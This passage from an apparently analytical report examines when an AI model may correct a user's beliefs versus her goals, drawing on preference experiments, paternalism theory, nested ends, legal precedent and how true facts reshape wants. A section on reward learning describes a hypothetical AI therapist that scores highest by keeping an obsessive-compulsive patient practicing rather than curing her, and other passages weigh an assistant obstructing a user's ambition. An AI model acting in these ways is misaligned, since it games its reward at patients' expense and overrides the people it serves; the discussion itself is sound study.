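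The students may have been trying to please the experimenters, so Benjamin and colleagues also invited them to revise pairs of answers that were already consistent. The students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs. They may also have made their answers consistent without getting any closer to what they wanted, in which case they might have revised them differently in each session. Their answers agreed across the two sessions 68.1% of the time before revision and 72.2% after it. This small gain is some evidence that they were settling on definite preferences. For one of the principles, concerning outcomes that could have happened but no longer can, reconsidering did not reduce the inconsistencies.

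Some students with circular preferences declined to rank the options when invited to. Their most common reason, given 45.6% of the time, was that they didn't know what they preferred. Dana might say the same about her flats, even after agreeing that her preferences are circular.

By contrast, when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against their answers to problems like Allais's in 1974, few of them changed their answers. The study had only 29 subjects and used hypothetical choices, but Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage’s axiom now?*, obtained a similar result from 147 people choosing for real money.

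How an experimenter presents the conflict seems to matter a good deal. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better than they were. They left out the absurd rules and displayed the gambles so that subjects could see what they might regret. In one problem, the gamble that looks better on paper has a 20% chance of paying nothing exactly when the other pays €30. Subjects could then revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. About 70% of the violations that the researchers could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that the subject rejected the rule and kept breaking it. The other 30% were mistakes that the subject corrected while endorsing the rule.

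In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They conclude that people see it as a mistake to violate transitivity or the rule that removing an option someone didn't choose shouldn't change her choice. They found no such evidence for the other four rules, including consistency, despite the 79% in the table. They suggest that people may not notice when they break the more complicated rules.

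An assistant that applied the recognition test by guessing would therefore often guess wrong. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, one of the more favorable to the test, people kept their original choices in half of the conflicts. The assistant would do better to show Dana the inconsistency and ask whether she considers it an error. The experiments also involved gambles and investments with small or imaginary stakes, so we can't tell from them whether someone who keeps postponing her portfolio would call that an error, or when the assistant should ask her.

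### Recognition after deliberation

People sometimes need time to recognize an error. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) discusses Mr. R., who is paralyzed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator after a riding accident. A few days later, fully competent, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. But two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse for now, because the shock has cut Mr. R. off from the values he has long lived by.

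Ben-Moshe calls this *internal* paternalism, because the intern judges Mr. R.'s decision by Mr. R.'s own values, either his deepest ones or those he would hold if he were more coherent and imagined his future more fully. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken practices *external* paternalism. Ben-Moshe adds a second requirement. Paternalism is easiest to justify if the person could also come to accept the standard being applied by deliberating, rather than through an irrational conversion or a blow to the head.

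This stops the regress well short of a perfect Dana, since an assistant could appeal only to an improved version of her that the actual Dana could reason her way to. But it allows far more than the means-end rule does. Suppose Dana used to say she could never bear an office job, and has wanted to be an analyst only since a friend became one. If her assistant believed she would agree after enough thought, it could treat the new ambition as a lapse from her real values and put obstacles in its way.

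Because the standard requires only that Mr. R. could agree, the doctors can refuse him without his agreement and keep claiming that he would agree until he has finished deliberating. Ben-Moshe accepts that this has to end at some point. If Mr. R. talks his situation through over a long period and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants. In the meantime, they should have to explain themselves to people who can hold them to account. These safeguards are sensible in a hospital, where an error may be fatal and colleagues are watching. An assistant advising Dana about courses has no colleagues watching it and can't cite the risk of a fatal error to justify obstructing her. It can invite her to think things over and still leave the choice to her.

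Ben-Moshe suggests that means paternalism may be the limiting case of internal paternalism, in which a person's present values are already her real ones. The means-end rule would then be a special case of a more general principle. But the fit isn't perfect, because Ben-Moshe sets aside the patient who values her health but reasons so badly about statistics that she will never see the value of a treatment. The means-end rule was designed for people like her, who are wrong about means.

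### Asking for permission

Dana could say which kinds of correction she wants. She might ask for accurate figures and checks on her arithmetic, and tell the assistant to keep its views on her career to itself. If Gerald Dworkin is right that paternalism means interfering without consent, a correction she has asked for isn't paternalistic, however far it goes.

The first stage of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment was permission of this kind. Before seeing the gambles, subjects could let a rule choose for them, and about 85% accepted each sensible rule. Under Herweg and colleagues' more neutral presentation, average acceptance was only 61%. When a rule later conflicted with their own choices, Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects dropped the rule in 13% of cases and kept both the rule and their choices in 37%. People who give permission in general terms may not foresee, or like, what it implies in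 a particular case.

Permission is most useful when a person's own preferences conflict, which is the problem the means-end rule handles worst. On a calm day, Dana can tell the assistant to side with her plan whenever she wants to put off the portfolio. Ben-Moshe cites a proposal by the philosopher Davis that when two of a person's preferences conflict, others should respect any third preference she has about how to settle the conflict. Dana's instruction is such a preference. If she can cancel it at any moment, it will be useless on Monday morning, but if she can never cancel it, she has given the assistant a good deal of power. She might choose something in between, such as a cancellation that takes effect a day later. The assistant would still be siding with her earlier preference against her later one, but on her instructions.

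Permission can't replace the means-end rule altogether. Most people will never write such instructions, so an assistant needs a default for whatever they haven't mentioned. Dana may also misunderstand what she is agreeing to. If she thinks "bias correction" means checking her sums, when it actually means overriding her taste for free Mondays, she has a false belief about what her permission would do. The assistant has to apply the means-end rule to correct that belief before it can rely much on her permission.

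### Five places to stop

Only the distinction between errors and attitudes leaves the means-end rule unchanged. The recognition test and Ben-Moshe's appeal to deliberation are different rules, which permit some changes that the means-end rule forbids and exclude some false beliefs that it covers. Permission keeps the means-end rule as a default that each person can extend. This seems the most defensible of the four, because Dana can get help with her Mondays without anyone else having to decide that her impatience is a mistake.

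The table compares five stopping points. The last four give nearly the same result for Dana's original question about the course and differ mainly in the other columns.

| Stopping point | The course | The postponed portfolio | The three flats | Her ambition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Enrolls her | Accepts each delay | Arranges every switch she asks for | Helps her pursue it |
| Means-end rule | Tells her that her chance is 20% | Tells her she will probably delay again, then accepts her decision | Tells her that three switches cost $300 and lead back to flat C | Leaves it alone |
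| Recognition test | Corrects her if she would accept the evidence | Treats the delay as an error only if she would agree that it is one | Shows her the circle and lets her choose what to change | Leaves it alone, unless she would readily see it as an error |
| Bias correction | Corrects her estimate | Gives next week the same weight as today, and presses her to start | Tells her what the switches cost | Leaves it alone, unless a bias produced it |
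| Full idealization | Does what a perfectly rational and informed Dana would choose | Has her work today if the ideal Dana would | Looks for the ideal Dana's ranking, which may not exist | May steer her toward another career |

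## Nested goals and the boundary between means and ends

For simplicity, this report has assumed that Dana's end is a job as a data analyst. If she wants the job for the money, it is a derived goal, like her wish to take the course, and the means-end rule no longer protects it. If people want nearly everything for the sake of something else, the rule may protect almost nothing, or it may protect whatever the assistant decides to call an end.

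### From castling to a fulfilling life

The end in chess seems obvious. Van Roy (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that a player cares about protecting her queen only because it helps her win.

Winning a chess game is the end only if we ignore why the player wants to win. Christiano considers a machine that chooses chess moves for someone. That person may want to castle, because castling looks best. He may also want to keep his bishop, win the game, have people respect his research team, and live a fulfilling life. At a finer level than the move itself, he may have preferences about each step of the machine's reasoning.

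Whether the machine is correcting a belief about means depends on which of the chess player's goals is the end. If the end is castling, the machine may point out that he can't castle while he is in check, and little else. If it is keeping the bishop, the machine may warn him that castling would lose it. If it is winning, the machine may recommend sacrificing the bishop. If he wants respect for his team, the machine may tell him that a good paper would do more than another win, and if he wants a fulfilling life, it may suggest that he stop playing.

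Christiano favored machines that serve narrow preferences. A machine with only a vague understanding of people could still work out that its user doesn't want to be killed, and would tend to ask before doing anything drastic. But he admitted he couldn't say exactly what separates narrow preferences from broad ones.

Sunstein sees the same difficulty in his own distinction between means paternalism and ends paternalism. Even the most ambitious meddling concerns only a person's means if her end is "for life to go well", but perhaps any interference concerns her ends if her end is to smoke this cigarette right now. He thinks the problem is worst when people procrastinate or change their minds. In such cases he would ask whether an intervention improves people's welfare over time, rather than whether it concerns means or ends, on the theory that this welfare is what they really care about. But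 that means choosing the broadest description of their ends, under which everything else is a means. Sunstein can do this because he has other limits, chiefly his preference for warnings and default settings, whereas an assistant that relied on the means-end rule alone would have no limit left.

Suppose Dana wants the course for the job, the job for the income, and the income so she can stop depending on her parents. The table shows what the rule would permit if the assistant treated each of these in turn as her end.

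| Her end | What the assistant may tell her | What it must leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the course | Another college teaches the same course for less | Her wish to take it |
| A job as an analyst | The course gives her a one-in-five chance of a job | Her choice of career |
| A higher income | Electricians in her town earn more than analysts | Her wish for more money |
| Living without her parents' help | She could already afford a flat in a cheaper town | Her wish for independence |
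| A life that goes well | Anything it believes about how to live | Nothing |

Sunstein's argument is convincing if the assistant is free to pick a row. But the first four rows describe links in Dana's own reasoning, so each is true or false of her. If she has never thought of the income as a route to independence, the fourth row is false. The assistant should therefore follow her reasons upward until she has no further reason, instead of picking a row itself. It may correct any link on the way, because each is a means-end belief.

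The last row is different because independence is part of what Dana would call a good life, not something she calculated would cause one. "A life that goes well" is largely a label for whatever she wants, and "getting what she wants" has the same defect. Fehige observes that someone who seeks to fulfill her desires has reason to cultivate desires she can satisfy together, and to get rid of a taste for cigarettes or for people who don't return her affection. He quotes Epictetus's advice to want events to happen as they do happen. That may be wise advice for a person to take, but an assistant that recorded "getting what she wants" as Dana's end could urge her to want whatever job was easiest to get, and call this advice about means.

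Following her reasons upward makes the rule more permissive than it seemed. If Dana wants the job only for the money, the assistant may tell her about electricians, even though that sounds like questioning her career. This seems right, since a friend who knew that she cared only about the money would mention it too. But the assistant could be wrong that money is her only reason. Suppose it is 90% sure, at each of the three links, that she wants the lower thing only for the sake of the higher one. If its errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all three is 0.9³, or about 73%. It therefore has good grounds to speak plainly about the link nearest to her request and to ask questions about the ones further up.

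### Would you still want it?

The obvious way to find out where Dana's reasons end is to ask her about each step, "Would you still want it if it did not lead to the next one?" Fred would say at once that he would not want box A without the diamond, and Dana would say the same about the course.

She may answer that she would still want the job, but less. The assistant then needs to ask how much less. Suppose she values the job at $20,000, but would value it at $5,000 if it paid no better than her present one. The other $15,000 depends on her belief about analysts' pay, which the assistant may correct. If the pay turned out to be no better, the portfolio would still be worth 0.5 × $5,000 − $500 = $2,000, and the course would be worth −$3,000. A goal that is partly a means and partly an end therefore needn't be hard to handle if she can put rough numbers on the parts.

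The question has a worse flaw. A person can answer "no" even when her goal isn't a means to something else. A climber would give up climbing if she knew that the next climb would kill her, but survival is a condition of her wanting to climb, not her purpose in climbing. Dana might likewise say that she wouldn't want to be an analyst if the work made her miserable. If an assistant concluded from this that she wants the job as a means to happiness, it could trace almost any of her goals to happiness in the same way, and would be back to the case in the last row of the table.

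A better question is "If you could have that some other way, would you still want this?" The climber can stay alive without climbing, and she still wants to climb. If Dana would lose interest in the job once she could have the same income without it, the job is a means to the income. The question works in most ordinary cases, though the person has to know which goal "that" refers to.

### When a means is part of the end

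Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two relations in what Aristotle calls "toward the end". Some things serve an end by causing it, as a cloak keeps someone warm or a drug relieves pain. Other things serve an end because their existence "counts in itself as the partial or total realization of the end". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* illustrates a similar distinction with a salad. Buying the watercress is a means to making the salad, whereas chopping the nuts is part of making it.

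An assistant that overlooks such constitutive means will give bad advice. Sunstein notes that some drivers enjoy the scenery or are nostalgic about a longer road. For them, the route is part of what they want from the journey. A navigation device that treated the route only as a way to arrive would save them twenty minutes but spoil the trip.

A belief about what is part of an end can be false, like any other factual belief. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz 2008) gives the example of a man who runs two miles because he wants some aerobic exercise. Running is itself exercise, not a cause of it. He could use a stationary bicycle instead, and he can compare the two by which is easier on his knees and whether the noise would bother the neighbors. If he thought that darts was aerobic exercise, an assistant could correct him, since what counts as aerobic exercise doesn't depend on what he wants.

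Now suppose Dana wants an interesting career and thinks data analysis would be one. The assistant may tell her how much of an analyst's week goes into fixing badly formatted data. But it can't look up whether a career with that much tidying would be interesting in her sense, because she hasn't decided what she means by "interesting". It also doesn't help to ask whether she would still want the job if she could have an interesting career some other way, because she can't compare the job with something she hasn't defined.

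Aristotle said that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Aurel Kolnai replied in *Deliberation Is of Ends*, and Dana's case shows why one might agree with that title, since most of her thinking will go into working out what she wants. Richardson's *Specifying ends* (1994) treats this kind of thinking as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to finding means to an end. It is possible because the ends we start with aren't absolute. Wanting an interesting career doesn't commit Dana to accepting every interesting job offer. She can narrow the goal to an interesting career that leaves her evenings free and still be pursuing her original goal.

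Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, raises the worry that people might specify their ends arbitrarily. But a person's other ends, which may conflict, bear on how best to specify any given one. An assistant that knows how much Dana loves her free time could therefore suggest the version with free evenings. That might be very useful, but it wouldn't be a correction, because she had no false belief on the subject. Quietly filtering out every job with evening work would settle the matter for her, which the means-end rule gives the assistant no authority to do.

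Some ends stay vague however long a person thinks about them. Suppose Dana wants to become good at statistics. One evening's study makes no noticeable difference, so she can truthfully say of any evening that skipping it won't matter. She will learn nothing if she skips them all, but an assistant that looks for a false belief about a single evening won't find one.

Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss projects of this kind, which nobody completes at any definite moment, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. The self-torturer accepts money for each of many tiny increases in pain, none of which he can feel, until he is in agony. They solve the puzzle by applying ordinary instrumental reasoning to vague projects. Their approach suggests what the assistant could say to Dana. She may be right that skipping any one evening makes no difference, and still be wrong to think that she can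 skip every such evening and learn statistics. That is a false means-end belief about a pattern of actions, so the rule covers it. How many evenings would be enough remains vague, and the assistant shouldn't claim to know an exact number.

John Dewey thought means and ends were more closely connected than this. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people can't sensibly value an end without considering what it takes to reach it, and that they revise their ends as they learn what reaching them involves. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story of villagers who first taste roast pork after a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then keep building houses and burning them down to eat it again.

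The joke is no problem for the means-end rule, because the villagers can value pork as much as ever and still notice that a house is worth more. Dewey's view is a problem for the rule only if a person puts no definite value on an outcome until she has considered what she would have to give up for it. The $20,000 value that Dana puts on the job may not have existed until somebody asked her that question. If so, she may give a higher figure when the assistant describes the salary first than when it describes the years of study first, and neither figure would misrepresent a value she already had.

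### Choosing something to care about

People also adopt ends for reasons. Schmidtz imagines a teenager, Kate, who has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants something to pursue. She settles on becoming a surgeon, and in time she wants this for its own sake. He calls her earlier wish a *maieutic* end, after Socrates's description of teaching as midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by acquiring other ends.

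Kate chose surgery to satisfy her teenage wish to settle on a career, which seems to make surgery a means to having one. Schmidtz denies this, because Kate's reason for choosing an end needn't be her reason for pursuing it. He says, for example, that he may have nurtured his own love of writing partly because it would help him get a job at a research university, but he could surely still want to write after he retires. If Kate wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to be one once she stopped caring about prestige. But after she settles on a career, she no longer has the goal of settling on one, and her commitment to surgery remains.

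Kate can still value having a career while the goal she pursues is surgery. This answers the possible objection that she never stops wanting a career and that this wish keeps her performing surgery. Schmidtz draws the comparison with his car, which he always values but would pursue only if he parked it on a hill and the brake failed.

His account makes the means-end rule depend on timing. While Dana is still choosing, she may think that data analysis would give her work she could care about. That is a belief about means, though an unusual one, because the means is adopting a new end. The assistant may tell her that most people who choose the field for this reason are bored within a year, if that is true. Once she has settled, her wish to find such work is gone, so the same remark no longer concerns a means to anything she is pursuing. Her answer to the question about substitutes also changes,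 because she would have accepted any career she could come to love before she settled, but now she wouldn't trade data analysis for another one.

The difficult period is when she has half settled, and there may be no fact about whether analysis is her end or only her leading candidate. The rule seems to let the assistant keep mentioning alternatives while the matter is open. But even if the information is accurate, a steady supply of alternatives could prevent her from ever settling, which was the whole point of choosing. Telling her about the other careers once is probably enough.

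While planning how to reach one goal, a person can also come to pursue another for its own sake. Fehige discusses Richardson's example of a politician who plans to impress voters by helping the homeless. As he thinks the plan over, he becomes appalled by their condition and wants to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson says that deliberation gave the politician a new final end, while Fehige says that it showed him an end he already had. They agree that he should now help.

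An assistant, however, has to act before the politician has finished thinking. On Fehige's view, an assistant that foresaw the change could cancel the photographers at once. If an end is whatever the politician now wants for its own sake, the assistant has to wait and let him decide when his ends have changed.

### The sailor who became a banker

People often acquire a new end without choosing it. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport described a man who went to sea to earn a living and later became a wealthy banker. He no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea, and the longing may even grow. Allport's many other examples of a means becoming an end include a student who takes a subject because the class meets at a convenient hour and stays absorbed in it for life, and a good workman who can't bring himself to do a careless job,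 even when careful work loses him money. Allport called such motives *functionally autonomous*, meaning that they grew out of earlier motives but no longer depend on them.

An assistant that worked out the banker's goals from his life story would get them wrong. He went to sea for the money and now has plenty of it, but that doesn't mean he has no reason to go sailing.

Allport supported his everyday examples with experiments, mostly on animals. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it after eating their fill. Rats trained to follow a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a short, easy one. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean them, and repeated the treatment four days later. A month after the start, no irritation was visible under a microscope, but the rats were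 still making many cleaning movements. Allport also cited industrial research in which workers sped up for a special incentive and kept the faster pace after the incentive ended.

These results show that behavior can outlast its original cause, but not that anyone has come to want it for its own sake. Even the rats kept to the long path only for a time. Allport's list of autonomous motives also mixes the love of music and good workmanship with stammering, phobias and an alcoholic's cravings, which came back every three weeks while he was confined without a drink. All of these outlast their origins, but most people with a phobia would be glad to lose it, whereas the banker would be delighted to go on a voyage.

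Both versions of the test question fail here. The alcoholic might truthfully say that he would still want a drink even if it brought him no relief, or if he could get relief some other way. It would be strange to conclude that drinking is one of his ends and that an assistant should help him pursue it. In his first year at sea, the sailor might have said that he was there only for the wages. He would have been right then, but by his tenth year this might have stopped being true without his noticing. People often find out that a means has become an end only when they no longer need it as a means.

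Later psychologists have studied how this happens, calling it means-goal fusion. In *It's About Time*, Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach (2018) compared immediate with delayed rewards for the same activity, such as a bonus paid right after a task or later. People who got the immediate reward were more intrinsically motivated, meaning they found the activity itself more rewarding. Woolley and Fishbach favor the explanation that an early reward ties the activity and its goal together in a person's mind.

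If they are right, an assistant can give a person a new end without discussing her ends at all. Suppose it congratulates Dana warmly every time she enrolls in a course, while the job is a year away and may never come. She may come to enjoy enrolling. If she then says she wants another course whether or not it leads anywhere, she will be reporting her wishes accurately, but the assistant will have helped to produce them.

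### The price of treating a means as an end

Mistaking a means for an end can lead to large losses, at least for a machine that acts on the mistake for a long time. In the three-state world that Marklund and colleagues studied, even a slight reward for standing on the stepping stone can keep a machine there forever. Suppose the reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −1 for each visit to the stepping stone, and 0 in the common state. After reaching the goal, the machine spends an average of 48 steps in the common state before it gets back to the stepping stone. A full round therefore takes 50 steps and yields 99, or about 2 per step, so a mistaken reward slightly above 2 for each step on the stepping stone is enough to make staying there look better.

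Suppose that the learned score gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1, because people evidently like to see the machine there. Then a full round scores 105 in 50 steps, or 2.1 per step, while standing still on the stepping stone scores 5 per step. So the machine stands still, and actually loses 1 per step. Any score for the stepping stone above about 2.04, only 2% of the goal's value, would have the same effect.

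In this world, the machine can rarely reach the valuable state but can repeat the worthless step without limit, and the damage depends on both. Marklund and colleagues expect the same combination to turn up elsewhere, and give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask such a patient to hold off washing her hands for perhaps a minute, and then for longer and longer. A system trained on transcripts of their work might learn to score the short abstentions as goals in themselves. Because a cured patient leaves and adds nothing more to its score, the system could score highest by keeping her practicing one-minute abstentions and never curing her.

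The error comes from how machines learn from people's choices. In one of Van Roy's examples, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid and places no value on any other square. She compares two short paths that don't reach the treasure and prefers the one that ends closer to it. The usual method assumes that she is judging only what happens along each path, so it infers that she likes the squares near the treasure. Marklund and colleagues show that if every comparison is between single steps from the same position, the method learns her estimate of each state's prospects, up to a constant, with no separate representation of her actual goal.

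Marklund and Van Roy have proposed a different model of choice, which adds a term for what the person expects to happen after the path ends, so that a system can learn her goals and her expectations separately. But Marklund and colleagues think that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example a small remaining error is enough. They also acknowledge that rewarding intermediate steps can speed up learning. Biologists use the same idea to explain why animals seem to have built-in desires for food and play, which serve reproduction only indirectly. So treating a means as an end isn't always a malfunction, and it isn't one in the banker who loves the sea.

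The opposite mistake, treating a goal as a means, can also do harm. An assistant that thought the banker wanted to sail only for the income would find a better investment for him and cancel his boat. Neither mistake does much harm if the assistant only tells people things, because they can correct it. Van Roy makes a similar point about King Midas, whose genie could have avoided the disaster by asking whether he meant food as well. Both mistakes become serious when the assistant acts on its guess for months without checking.

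### The client who would not admit guilt

Lawyers have long distinguished between means and ends, and have had to decide what to do when the distinction is unclear. Under Rule 1.2(a) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a lawyer must abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and consult the client about the means. According to the official comment, clients normally defer to their lawyers on technical and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to clients on questions such as how much to spend and whether the case might hurt other people. This deference to clients reflects the fact that they care about some means in their own right.

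In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the United States Supreme Court had to decide what a client's objective was. Louisiana had charged Robert McCoy with murdering three members of his estranged wife's family. He insisted that he had been in another state and that corrupt police officers had killed them. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence was overwhelming and the best hope of saving McCoy's life was to admit the killings and ask the jury for mercy. McCoy objected furiously, but English told the jury that McCoy had committed the killings. The jury convicted McCoy and sentenced him to death.

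If McCoy's objective was to stay alive, English was choosing a means, and probably a better one than McCoy's. The Court ruled six to three that the choice was not English's to make, and McCoy got a new trial. Justice Ginsburg wrote that a defendant may want above all to avoid the disgrace of admitting that he killed members of his family, or may prefer a small chance of being cleared to a life in prison. She described such decisions as "choices about what the client's objectives in fact are".

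Justice Alito, in dissent, described the same events as a disagreement about tactics. English had conceded only that McCoy killed the victims, and had argued that McCoy lacked the intent required for first-degree murder. On that description, both men wanted to avoid a first-degree murder conviction and disagreed about how to do it. This is Sunstein's problem about levels of description, in a capital case.

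The Court did not have to find out why McCoy refused. He may have cared about his name more than his life, or he may have believed, wrongly, that a jury would accept his story. English had given McCoy his view of the evidence, and McCoy still objected. That was enough to make the decision McCoy's. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), a lawyer explained a similar plan several times to a client who neither agreed nor objected. The Court allowed the concession because the client had never stated an objective that the concession would override.

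An assistant could treat doubtful goals in much the same way. While it is unclear whether Dana wants something as a means or as an end, the assistant may tell her what it knows, as it would about a means. When it acts, it should treat her decision as final, as it would with an end, and should not replace the goal or pursue more of it than she asked for. The last condition matters because of the stepping stone. An assistant that took courses to be one of Dana's ends and looked for more of them would be making the machine's mistake. If she has said nothing either way, the assistant can go by its best guess in small matters, though the stakes in *Nixon* make that case an uncomfortable model for large ones.

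The means-end rule is still useful despite the blurred line, because many requests fall clearly on one side of it. Fred has no attachment to box A, and Dana would drop the course if she knew the figures. Sunstein, who did much to show the problems with the distinction, also warns against being "too fussy or clever" about it. A label showing a car's fuel costs pushes buyers slightly toward caring about fuel rather than acceleration, but most buyers already cared about money, so he counts the label as mainly about means.

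The rule is vague in common cases as well as odd ones. Careers, marriages and homes are usually at once means, parts of larger ends, and ends in themselves, and people are often still deciding what they want from them. The assistant can use the rule to decide fairly exactly what to correct when Dana asks for help with an application form. But if she asks for help choosing a career, it may correct her beliefs about salaries and working hours, and much of the rest is hers to settle.

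## How true information can change what a person wants

An assistant that sticks to facts about salaries and working hours may change what Dana wants as well as what she believes. In theory, it can correct her forecasts, p, without changing her utilities, u, but hearing a fact may change both. Whether the rule leaves her ends alone therefore depends partly on how people react to facts.

### Three ways a fact can change a wish

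In the simplest case, a derived goal weakens or disappears, as when Dana loses interest in the course. A defender of the rule can welcome this, since a wish that exists only because of a belief should end when the belief does.

Vivid or repeated facts can also weaken or strengthen a goal directly. Suppose Dana already knows that analysts spend half the week tidying badly formatted data, and still wants to be one. Every morning for a month, her assistant sends her a video of an analyst doing this work. The videos teach her nothing new, but by the end of the month she may no longer want the job.

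An assistant has to choose which facts to mention, and its choice can draw a person's attention to one of her goals and away from the others. If it describes every job opening by its salary, she may start choosing by salary, even though she cares just as much about free evenings.

It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Caryn Tran and three colleagues interviewed 17 American high school students about block-based coding, in which students build programs by snapping pieces together instead of typing. Many students look down on it. According to Northwestern University's *Why Do High Schoolers See Block-Based Coding as "Not Real"?* (2026), they tend to believe that computer science is about learning as many languages as possible, that blocks are for little children, and that frustrating activities are the fault of the blocks. The researchers found that such beliefs can change when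 students see contrary evidence. Tran suggests showing students that professional mobile apps can be made with blocks.

*Constructive Alignment*, which Tran co-wrote, cites this research as having found that correcting students' beliefs changes their educational preferences. The interviews can't support that claim, because the students were looking back on how their views had formed. A review of the study, CHI 2026 map's *Starting From Scratch Again and Again*, also quotes the researchers as saying that they did not test interventions. Still, if the preferences do change, the reason may well be harmless. A student who avoids blocks because she wants to make real apps, and thinks blocks can't produce them, should lose her objection when she sees a real app made with blocks. But a student who avoids blocks only because she is embarrassed to use a children's tool may keep avoiding them, since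 the app doesn't address her embarrassment.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt argued that people should test their desires through a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. A person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. He ruled out praise, threats and the therapist's prestige, so that any change would come from the information alone.

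Brandt based the procedure on a theory about where desires come from. People pick up many of them by association, for example from untypical experiences or from going without something in childhood, and Brandt thought that repeated exposure to the facts could undo the association. Suppose Dana craves prestige because her parents praised her only when she came first. She knows they would now be happy with any career she chose, but knowing this has never changed the craving. The craving might fade if she reminded herself of this fact every time she felt it.

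An assistant could take Dana through this procedure without saying anything false or telling her what to want. But the means-end rule gives it no reason to, because she wants prestige for its own sake and may be right about how to get it. Brandt's procedure idealizes her ends using only information, so anyone who thinks that sticking to the truth is enough to protect a person's ends has to decide whether a desire that fades in this way was mistaken.

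In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard doubted that a desire must be mistaken if vividly imagining the facts would remove it. Someone who kept vividly in mind what goes on inside people's bodies while they eat might become too disgusted to dine in company. There was nothing wrong with his wish to have dinner with his friends, even though everything he imagined was true. The facts would put him off much as a bad smell would, without giving him a reason to stay at home.

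A defender of Brandt could answer that the disgust would also fade with enough repetition, as medical students get used to dissection. That may be true, but then the verdict on the dinner depends on how long the repetition continues and how squeamish the man is, and neither seems very relevant to whether dinner with friends is worth wanting.

Connie Rosati raised a further difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Taking in a lot of vivid information changes a person, and may change her temperament and what she cares about. Anyone who appeals to the informed person's reactions therefore has to explain why those reactions have any authority over the person she used to be. Rosati also doubted that anyone could appreciate every possible life from the inside at once, because appreciating some lives may require traits that experiencing other lives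 would destroy. It is hard to see, for instance, how one person could fully grasp both an untroubled religious faith and the loss of it.

The assistant is in a worse position than Brandt's ideal therapist because it can't show Dana everything. She might lose interest in data analysis after watching thirty videos of spreadsheets, or become keener after thirty of analysts uncovering fraud, so the effect on her ambition would depend on who chose the videos.

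Vivid information can legitimately be used to correct forecasts that people don't revise after seeing plain numbers. Sunstein describes an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which participants estimated their chances of experiencing eighty misfortunes, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease. Participants then learned the average risk for people like them and estimated again. They adjusted their estimates more readily when the news was better than expected than when it was worse. If Dana still overrated her own chance after hearing the 20% figure, talking with a few unemployed graduates might lower her estimate, and the rule would allow that.

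Sunstein also points out that a graphic warning may change what people prefer without changing what they believe. The assistant can check whether Dana has a false belief by asking for her forecast. If she already says 20%, she has no false belief for a more vivid presentation to correct.

### The fuel label and the unmentioned features

Sunstein uses the label that shows a car's fuel costs over one year or five as an example of how true facts can favor one concern. He considers the label mainly about means, but he notes that the government chose to require one for fuel and not for acceleration or "coolness." American officials also considered giving each car a letter grade for fuel economy and decided against it, partly because buyers might have mistaken it for a grade of the whole car. Sunstein's objection would apply even without that mistake, because grading one feature out of many makes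 people pay more attention to it.

Suppose Dana rates one job 8 for pay and 3 for free evenings, and another 5 for pay and 8 for free evenings. If she cares equally about both, the second job scores higher, 13 to 11. If seeing true salary figures for a month leads her to give pay double weight, the first job scores higher, 19 to 18, even though she was never wrong about either job.

Sunstein imagines a government that could see everything a person cares about and give her accurate information about all of it. He says this government would affect only her means. An AI assistant can get closer to this than a car label can, since it can ask Dana what matters to her and look up both the pay and the hours. But it still has to present some information first, and she will stop reading at some point.

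He also allows selective disclosure when it focuses on what people lack information about. This is a reasonable principle for the assistant to follow. It justifies dwelling on the course's success rate, because Dana's estimate is 60 percentage points too high, but not repeating salaries she already knows.

### Changed beliefs and unchanged votes

Experiments can test how often facts change more than beliefs, and most of the relevant ones are about politics. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments from the 2016 American presidential campaign. In the first, about 4,200 people read either an article on birdwatching or one about Donald Trump's claims that crime was rising. Some versions of the crime article added official figures showing a long decline in crime, and some of these also quoted Trump's campaign chairman dismissing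 the figures.

The fact-check made even Trump's supporters more accurate about crime. In one of the two samples, their average answer about the trend in crime was 4.17 after the uncorrected claim and 3.31 after the fact-check, on a five-point scale where higher numbers mean more crime. But the fact-check had no significant effect on their opinion of Trump.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to watch a presidential debate and then showed half of them a correction of Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. The correction reduced his supporters' error about unemployment there by about half a point on a five-point scale. Five days later, it had made no detectable difference to how people intended to vote. Similarly, Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) found that fact-checks of Trump's false claims before the 2020 election increased confidence in the election's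 integrity, mainly among Democrats and Independents, but found no evidence of an effect on voting.

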